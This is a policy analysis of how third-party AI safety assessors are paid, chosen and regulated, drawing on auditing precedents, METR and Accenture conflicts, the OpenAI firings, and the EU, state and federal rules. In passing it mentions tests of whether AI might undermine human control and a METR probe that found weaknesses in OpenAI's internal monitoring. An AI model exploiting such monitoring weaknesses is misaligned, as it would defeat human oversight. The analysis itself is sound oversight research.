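A company can also get a clean report from honest assessors by shopping around. If three assessors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a serious problem, a company that tries all three and publishes only the best report has a 49% chance of getting a clean one. The public may never hear about an assessor whose draft the company disliked. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would prevent this kind of shopping around.

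An assessor that refuses fees still needs the developer to give it access. AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum conditions for independent assessments. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1 partly because it can't stop an assessor's hope of future access from influencing its current assessment.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that payment causes biased reports comes from pollution control in India. In the state of Gujarat, certain factories have to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial involving 473 factories. About half kept the normal system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor.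 For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards, which the researchers called *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

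Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. False readings tended to fall just below the limit, as if the auditors had chosen numbers that would pass.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come just from choosing more honest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

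Because the researchers tested the changes together, the trial can't show how much central payment would achieve on its own. In terms of the earlier calculation, random assignment and central payment removed the $300,000 cost of honesty, while back-checks raised the 5% chance of discovery. A reform that made only one of these changes might achieve much less.

AI companies pick their own assessors, as companies do under Gujarat's normal system, but measurement is much harder for AI. An engineer can sample the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If two assessors disagree about that, either could be wrong, even if both are honest.

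Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could punish them, which is probably why better reports led to less pollution. An AI developer can ignore an honest report from a voluntary assessment. However, journalists and rival experts read METR's reports, while Gujarat's auditors inspected obscure factories and had no such audience. AI assessors may therefore be more honest than those auditors were before the trial. The trial is good evidence that who hires and pays an assessor affects its findings, but its 80% figure can't be used to predict the size of the effect in AI.

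### What financial auditing requires

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, so regulators have written rules to limit the damage. Congress tightened the US rules in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. The main rules today come from US law and the accountancy profession's international code of ethics:

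- **Fees.** An auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Under the international code, if a listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for five years in a row, the firm normally has to stop auditing it.
- **Hiring.** In the US, independent members of the board choose the listed company's auditor and set its pay. The managers whose work the auditor checks don't.
- **Other business.** US auditors can't keep the books or design the financial systems of a company they audit, and can't go into business with it.
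- **Cooling-off.** A US firm can't audit a company if the chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. The lead audit partner also has to step aside after five years.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Accenture is a consultancy that helps large organisations adopt new technology. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will test models and their safeguards, red-team the models and assess their alignment.

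Anthropic will pay its independent evaluator directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). When it announced the funding, the company said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that it was paying because neither existed yet. It was unusually frank in acknowledging the problem.

Fees alone probably give Anthropic little influence over Accenture as a whole. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. The fees might influence Faculty's managers more, because the contract would be very large for one division.

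The commercial partnership is more worrying, because a damning report on Claude's safety could hurt Accenture's own sales. In December 2025 the two companies created the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* says the group will train around 30,000 people. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Amodei called "our largest ever deployment". The group also helps other businesses use Claude, and Anthropic announced a joint product to help companies' technology chiefs adopt AI, so Accenture earns money when its clients trust Claude.

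A financial auditor in this position would risk penalties. In 2004 a judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months because it had developed and marketed software with PeopleSoft while auditing that company's accounts.

Anthropic has since said in its October update that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it is too big to depend on Anthropic, but a test that also ruled out joint products would be much harder for it to pass.

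Using Accenture still has some advantages. It has seen many businesses use AI, and it could hire and train assessors faster than a small non-profit. It also has a reason to report faults, because its other clients would be angry to learn that it had hidden one in software they use. The arrangement would be more credible if Accenture published its fees from Anthropic, kept Faculty's assessors apart from the people who sell Claude, and did not tie the assessors' bonuses to Claude's sales.

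### Donations, fees and free tokens

The non-profits and specialist firms have made different choices about money. Apollo Research explains its choices in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Transluce in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, and METR on its website.

| Assessor | Money from developers | Money from developers' staff or other sources | Conflicts among its own staff |
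|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but substantial free tokens | Donations from charities and individuals; none from employees of frontier developers | Reduces them where it can and discloses the rest |
| Apollo Research | Generally charges the market rate | Refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it assesses | Recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation |
| Transluce | Allows fees if disclosed; no paid evaluations as of November 2026 | In 2025, 32% of revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees | Recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse |

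Apollo argues that assessors should earn a fair price for their work, as they do in established industries. It refuses any payment that depends on the result. An open fee has some advantages over favours of unrecorded value, and it lets an assessor grow without finding a rich donor. Even with an open fee, Apollo could still lose future contracts by upsetting a client.

Transluce took no money from AI developers in 2025, but 38% of its revenue came from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The donations had no conditions attached, and there is no evidence that they changed any finding. They still complicate Transluce's work at OpenAI, because employees of Anthropic, a competitor, gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's employees did. Transluce publishes these percentages, which few organisations do.

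An assessor can also receive investment from a competitor of the company it assesses. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, about a year and a half before OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers, so bias in a public report is less of a concern than confidentiality. OpenAI might reasonably want to know what Anthropic can see as an investor.

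### Can METR be a check on Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Gyges wrote this in September, a few days after Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared the role to bank supervision.

The main objection concerns personal ties between assessors and AI company employees. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to turn down the audit. Accountants can't normally audit people they have lived with or dated, and the same concern applies to the managers who control their careers.

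Gyges also points out that the free tokens METR accepts are developers' main product and could be worth millions of dollars. METR's donors have indirect links to Anthropic, too. Its most recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the money Coefficient gave RAND was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

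The remaining objections are that METR had about 35 employees while Anthropic had thousands, and that Anthropic could remove METR whenever it liked, which METR's staff would know.

METR's funding rules address part of the argument. METR can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, a stricter rule than Transluce's. It also has many other donors and raised enough in 2026 to survive without the RAND money. Some free tokens are unavoidable because an assessor can't test a model without using it. But METR says it also uses them for research and engineering. It could now afford to buy tokens for that work and accept free ones only for evaluations.

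METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its rules are. In May 2026 it rejected much of Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. In November it questioned whether the company was still below its own warning threshold and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. An organisation that wanted to protect its friends could easily have avoided saying these things.

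However, in every review it has published of an Anthropic risk report, METR has agreed that the danger was low at the time. METR may be right, but readers would see the same pattern if it were willing to criticise its friends' arguments but reluctant to tell them to stop. The reviews so far don't show which explanation is correct. A model whose risk METR considered unacceptable would be a much stronger test of its independence.

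Rules on staff conflicts of interest would help in the meantime. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in the report. An accounting firm would normally take such a person off the audit. METR's team was also small enough that one person's judgement could have greatly affected the assessment. Readers who see the disclosure know that a finding may be biased, but they can't tell by how much.

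He also objects that AEF-1 covers only whether staff work for a developer while they assess it. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and later worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in either direction. A four-year ban on all assessment work would waste scarce expertise, but METR could keep former employees off assessments of their old company for a year or two while they worked on others.

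Some critics suspect assessors of the opposite bias. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some assessors have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has paid particular attention to catastrophes that AI might cause. Assessors who share this concern might exaggerate the danger, but friendship with Anthropic's staff might lead them to play it down. The two biases could partly cancel out, but not reliably.

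Gyges is right about METR's social ties and its dependence on Anthropic's permission, and METR's good conduct so far doesn't remove either. But METR has found faults that readers of Anthropic's reports could not have found, and even a friendly assessor can be useful if it shows its reasoning. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR could do this without Anthropic's agreement, and the review would cost little compared with the money METR has raised.

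### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors learn many things only by talking to employees, so they also depend on those employees feeling safe to talk. On 1 October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The headline of *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links the three to the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

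The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

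In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three fired employees describe OpenAI's reasons for firing them as pretexts. They allege that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. They also feared that it would retreat from its promise to let in outside assessors.

OpenAI denies this. It said an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called their conduct a breach of trust and said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. It also denied abandoning its commitment on outside assessors.

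A company must be able to discipline people who mishandle secrets, and inviting METR to investigate one incident doesn't entitle every employee to show METR everything. But OpenAI did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether its response was fair. METR's involvement doesn't settle that question either, because the researchers could have broken a rule while honestly trying to help an investigation.

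Other employees may be discouraged from talking to assessors, whoever is right. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to tell assessors as little as possible. OpenAI later listed employees with whom Apollo Research may talk freely, which partly helps. The list restricts the assessors, but it gives the employees on it the clear permission that Korbak says he thought he had.

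OpenAI and METR kept working together. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published on 22 October, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses. In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of its four embedded assessors. This is some evidence that OpenAI was not trying to punish METR, though it reveals little about how safe its employees feel.

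Future contracts could better protect employees by listing the subjects they may discuss with an assessor and requiring someone outside management, such as a board committee, to review any dismissal that arises from such a conversation. Contracts could also require the company to tell the assessor when it dismisses a source, so that the assessor can ask the reviewer whether the dismissal cut off a line of inquiry.

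### Other ways to pay and choose

In a *pooled fund*, developers or charities contribute money, and trustees who don't work for any developer hire the assessors. Anthropic's pledge implies spending $200 million a year, which would pay for about 40 AAL-3 audits at $5 million each. That price is consistent with Brundage and colleagues' estimate of several million dollars a year. Without waiting for its competitors, Anthropic could hand its evaluation budget to trustees now and let them decide whether Accenture was the right choice.

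The trustees of a voluntary fund might worry about upsetting their largest contributor, just as an assessor worries about upsetting a client. Developers could reduce this worry by paying several years in advance, with no right to take the money back. But a fund that depended on one company would still be in a weak position when that money ran out.

A *levy* is a compulsory payment, which a government could set according to a developer's revenue or computing power. The US nuclear regulator recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but they can't choose their inspectors or stop paying after a bad report. An AI levy would also need to prevent developers from choosing their assessors. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a different federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation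 for leniency. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. If several countries ran AI levies with different assessors, a developer might move its work to the country with the most lenient one.

*Insurers* might hire an assessor before agreeing to cover a developer. They would want an accurate report rather than a flattering one, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This should work best for fairly common losses, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files. The incentive is weaker for catastrophes, where the insurer may bear only a small share of the harm. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster costs $50 billion, that share is 1%. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some would rather not cover them.

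*Random assignment* addresses both assessor shopping and repeat business, but it needs several qualified assessors for each job. OpenAI's four assessors have different skills, so swapping Goodfire for METR at random would make little sense. A public body or the trustees of a fund could keep a panel for each subject, clear its members in advance to handle secrets, and choose one at random. The developer might be allowed to reject one name without giving a reason, which would let it avoid an assessor it had grounds to distrust but not pick a favourite.

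A random draw would work better with back-checks, as in Gujarat. If an assessor reports 100 findings, 10 of them false, and a second team rechecks 10 at random, the chance that it picks at least one false finding is about 67%. The second team might not recognise a false finding when it rechecks one, particularly if the finding rests on a disputed judgement, so back-checks suit scored tests and logs better than broad opinions about risk.

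Even if well-funded trustees chose the assessor by a fair lottery, the developer could still refuse to let the assessor in, unless a law or a contract that the developer couldn't easily cancel gave the assessor a right of access.

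## Standards, accreditation and legal duties

A private contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a developer that dislikes one assessor's terms can look for another. Outside rules could set minimum terms for everyone, set qualifications for assessors, and penalise those who do the work badly. Assessors have written some minimum terms themselves, and several governments have passed laws on outside checks, but as of December 2026 no rule in force for frontier models does all three.

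### The assessors' own standard

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members are assessors. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). SecureBio also helped write it and has published an account of how it applies the standard.

| Heading | What SecureBio does | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, asks for another without safety filters or safety training, and says so publicly if its access was too limited | The developer can refuse the request |
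| Conflicts of interest | Charges for some assessments and not others, discloses which, and never lets payment depend on the result | The hope of future work |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public report | How long a developer may take to check the report for confidential information |
| Transparent methods and results | Names the tests, tools, settings and model versions, and the period of access | Outsiders can't rerun the private tests |
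| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous biology and protected intellectual property, and says whether this affects its conclusions | Who settles a dispute over what counts as protected |

Under the last heading, developers have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test questions entirely private and comparing a model's scores on those with its scores on questions that others have seen. If a model scored 80% on the shared questions and 50% on equally hard private ones, the shared questions might well have been in its training data.

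The Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. METR adopted it with its Frontier Risk Report, from which companies could withdraw without public disclosure. METR wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see. A reader told only that an assessment followed AEF-1 would not know that a company could have withdrawn this way.

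An adopter also judges its own compliance. If it breaks a clause, it may embarrass itself, but nobody can suspend it or fine it.

### The open letter of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Altman promised outsiders employee-like access to OpenAI, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Miles Brundage, and staff of Transluce and METR, all in a personal capacity. The letter asks every frontier developer to accept five conditions:

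1. Assessors are independent and have full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never tie payment to findings.
2. Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Assessors can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, subject only to time-limited redactions for specified reasons. They can also speak directly to the company's board.
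4. Assessors have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
5. Assessors get the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

Accenture would have trouble meeting the first condition, because it sells services built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's November assessment might satisfy the third condition, but only if they were temporary. The letter accepts intellectual property and public safety as reasons for redaction.

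OpenAI's November agreements fall well short of the fifth condition. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, had signed the letter, yet two months later Transluce accepted access that it said was not employee-like. This was a reasonable compromise, because Transluce would otherwise have learned much less. But if every assessor compromises in the same way, the developer never has to meet the condition. A law could prevent this by guaranteeing every assessor the same minimum access, so that none would lose work by insisting on it.

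### What an ISO certificate attests

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for *AI management systems*. These are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. The company has to assess risks, put people in charge of them, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside certifier checks the documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate usually lasts three years, and the certifier returns regularly during that time. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

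In this system, unlike AEF-1, national accreditation bodies check the certifiers and can withdraw their accreditation. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that a company has working procedures. But it covers only the part of its operations that the company submitted, and the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The certifier does not have to test whether a model can help make a weapon.

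A check of a company's procedures can miss serious problems with its product. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French breast implant manufacturer that was secretly using industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules then in force did not generally oblige the certifier to examine the implants, read the company's business records or make unannounced visits. The certifier had to do more only if something suggested a problem.

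Standards for testing the models themselves are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 nine countries and the EU, working together as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, issued guidance for third-party evaluators, but it covers only automated tests. In August the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on an evaluation framework meant to suit everything from simple statistical models to AI agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Guidance that broad can improve how people plan and report tests, but it is unlikely to determine how many clean trials would justify trusting an agent with a company's research code.

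### What the law requires

The White House Accord is unenforceable, so the binding duties come from elsewhere.

| Rule | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluation of the most capable models, with exemptions | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | None required; developers disclose how far they used outsiders | In force since January 2026 |
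| New York, RAISE Act | None required; disclosure much like California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Audits begin in January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the biggest developers | Bill in Congress |

Under the EU's Code, signatories should have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience testing models, and good security. The developer has to give them adequate access, time and information, but the Code leaves much of what "adequate" means to be worked out in practice.

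A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than a comparable earlier model that is already acceptably safe. This avoids wasting experts' time on small updates, though the developer itself makes the comparison. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Developers send the outsiders' reports to the EU's AI Office, or explain why there are none, so at least one public authority can challenge a weak explanation. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. The AI Act still applies to Meta, but the Act doesn't require outsiders to do the testing.

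California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. The law sets no minimum for outside involvement, so a company could apparently comply by truthfully reporting that it had used no outside evaluators. That disclosure would be public, and the state can fine a developer for a false statement.

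New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because developers will use their models in all three.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, though New York City already required bias audits of hiring software. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). These developers will have to publish summaries of the audits. According to Wilson Sonsini, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so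 a person harmed by a model could not use it to sue over a missing audit.

Illinois will have auditors check *compliance*, meaning whether a company does what it promised in its framework. If a company promises to test every new model for hacking ability but uses a test that is much too easy, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance. The auditor would still catch a company that skipped its own test before a hurried launch, which readers currently have little way to discover.

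### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a check of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Its requirements depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation* licensed by the Department of Commerce.

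Several of its provisions would change the practices that developers and assessors now negotiate in private:

- The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff, and its work would cover models that the developer uses only internally.
- It would report at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.
- It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time.
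- If an official thought a redaction in the public version was too broad, the department could read the full report privately and rule on it.
- A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of each violation.

The bill's test of adequacy is less satisfactory. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. This is sensible in principle, but nobody can measure catastrophic risk from AI precisely, and a new model's benefits are also hard to estimate. A verifier could approve almost any model by assuming large enough benefits. The department would have to write rules that narrow this discretion.

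The main penalty for bad verification would be losing the licence. The department would have to revoke it if, for example, the verifier's methods became obsolete or models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a good reason to put unwelcome findings in writing.

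The bill would protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A small non-profit could hardly accept the work if one mistake exposed it to billions of dollars in claims. But the protection would also cover negligence, and the section on verifiers sets fines for developers but not for verifiers. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower protection that depends on the auditor following established best practice.

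The bill is not close to becoming law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

The federal proposal would also stop states from imposing their own duties on auditing and verifying frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause. Developers would then face one set of rules instead of several. But Congress could end Illinois's audits before they began, and the public would be worse off if the federal replacement arrived late.

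State legislators have considered licensed verifiers too. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and an early version would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. The legislature did not pass it that year. Such a defence would encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also give them a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier.

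### Anthropic's draft and the question of licences

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to people in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a temporary order first and defend it afterwards. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft the weaker of the two. Anthropic agreed to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws, saying the wording was not precise enough.

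There are good reasons to avoid licences. An official who can license assessors can also exclude those who embarrass the government or a favoured company. A new group with an original test might also have to wait months for a licence before using the test. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses these concerns by listing the grounds for granting and revoking a licence and providing for expert panels to advise on them.

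Without licences, though, a developer could meet a legal duty by hiring the least demanding assessor it could find. The law could reduce this risk in other ways, such as having someone else choose the assessor. If developers keep the choice, the advocates of licensing have the better argument on this point.

Licensing verifiers will not entirely stop developers from looking for lenient ones. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, expects verifiers to compete, because developers will avoid those that are slow, incompetent or expensive. It relies on the threat of losing a licence to maintain standards. That could work if the department is good at recognising poor work and can tell an efficient verifier from one that finishes quickly by skipping the hard questions.

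### The case for an auditor of auditors

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee financial auditors. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for them, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or bar them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board and approves its standards. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees.

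Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar non-profit for AI. The government would have the final say on its standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme with several grades and endorsements for particular specialities. This would suit the field because providers do different jobs, and a customer could learn little from a single licence about which ones a provider can do. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes some providers that attack systems to find weaknesses, some that bring in doctors or hiring managers, and some that sell testing software.

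The main argument for such a body is that it could examine evidence readers can't see. Its inspectors could read METR's files on Anthropic, check whether the redacted material supports the published conclusion, and report on the quality of the work without revealing secrets. They could do the same for an assessor that no journalist or rival expert follows.

The accounting board's record suggests that inspections do find bad work. In 2023 its inspectors found that about 46% of the audits they reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, usually too little evidence for the auditor's opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still a poor result after two decades of supervision. The accounting firm KPMG obtained leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, through former board employees, and revised some of its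 paperwork before the inspections. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI oversight board would hire from an even smaller community and would need to guard its inspection plans closely.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* prefers the example of Germany's TÜV associations, private inspection bodies that grew out of efforts to stop steam boilers exploding. It calls for trusted institutions to be in place before the first AI disaster. The two ideas are compatible, because someone would still have to inspect the inspection bodies themselves. The breast implant case, for example, involved a TÜV company.

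### Objections and replies

Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could turn into box-ticking. An assessor who fears losing accreditation has a reason to complete every required step and avoid unusual judgements. METR's most useful criticism of Anthropic in May was that a survey's answer options made a reassuring result too easy to get. A checklist written in advance would probably not have included that problem. Supporters of accreditation reply that auditors should remain free to choose their methods. Inspectors could judge reasoning as well as paperwork, for example by redoing part of an assessment. This is a good answer if the inspectors are as skilled as the assessors, but less skilled inspectors will tend to check whatever is easiest.

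Rules can also become outdated. The accounting board adopted the profession's existing standards as a temporary measure in 2003 and was still replacing some of them more than twenty years later. AI assessors could not work with methods that old. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and verifiers to explain how they will keep their methods up to date. Brundage and colleagues propose that the oversight body write standards itself, because it could move faster than a government department. Fixed rules could safely cover conflicts of interest, access and redaction, which change slowly, while guidance that the body could revise within weeks would cover the choice of tests.

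The shortage of assessors is harder to solve. METR had about 35 employees in September 2026 and already worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If five very large developers each needed ten full-time assessors, they would need 50 in total, not counting anyone the oversight board hired. Strict independence rules would shrink the supply further. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and officials could reasonably ask whether METR's free tokens and social ties, or Accenture's joint business with Anthropic, are compatible with that requirement.

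Supporters expect a legal duty to create steady demand and so persuade more people to train for the work. The bill also lets a licensed verifier subcontract to specialists, so a small biology group could contribute without being able to assess a whole company. But the field will take time to grow, and the bill's allowance for this could cause long delays. The biggest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the department first licensed one with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the first licence came that October, the duty might not apply until October 2028, and if nobody qualified, it would never apply. Temporary licences for narrow subjects would let some checks start sooner.

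Critics of AI regulation often say it protects incumbents because fixed costs hurt small companies more than large ones. The bill's sponsors reply that it targets only the largest developers. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it focuses on a "handful of companies" and spares startups.

The figures mostly support the sponsors. A developer that only just qualified for the yearly audit would have average revenue of about $17 million a year and AI spending of about $333 million. A $1 million audit would equal 6% of its revenue but only 0.3% of its AI spending. A company that can raise that much money to train models can afford the audit. The objection would become more serious if officials added many other duties, or if smaller companies' customers began to demand the same audits.

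Accreditation could also protect incumbent *assessors*. METR and SecureBio helped write AEF-1, and staff of several existing assessors contributed to Brundage and colleagues' proposal. If their standards became the entry requirement, a newcomer with different methods might struggle to qualify. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on barriers to entry and on verifiers' independence. An oversight board could go further by reserving places on its standards committees for people who don't work for assessors or developers.

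Some inspection could start without waiting for Congress. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent reviews of audits and publish the results. Reviewers would need developers' permission to see confidential files and couldn't revoke anyone's licence, but they could compare published reports with AEF-1 clause by clause and name the assessors whose work fell short.

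## Whether commissioned assessments find problems and change decisions

No public register lists the outside assessments that AI developers commission. Three groups have tried to describe the practice as it stood in 2025, each with a different method.

### How many developers use outside assessors

The widest count comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The team asked 23 companies to report what they disclose about their leading models, using a list of 100 items, and seven agreed. The team compiled reports on six more companies from public documents, partly with an AI agent, and checked the agent's findings by hand. Two researchers scored each item separately. Five of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks.

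This is a count of disclosures, so it can understate or overstate the use of assessors. A company that hires assessors without naming them gets no point, while one that says it has hired nobody gets the point.

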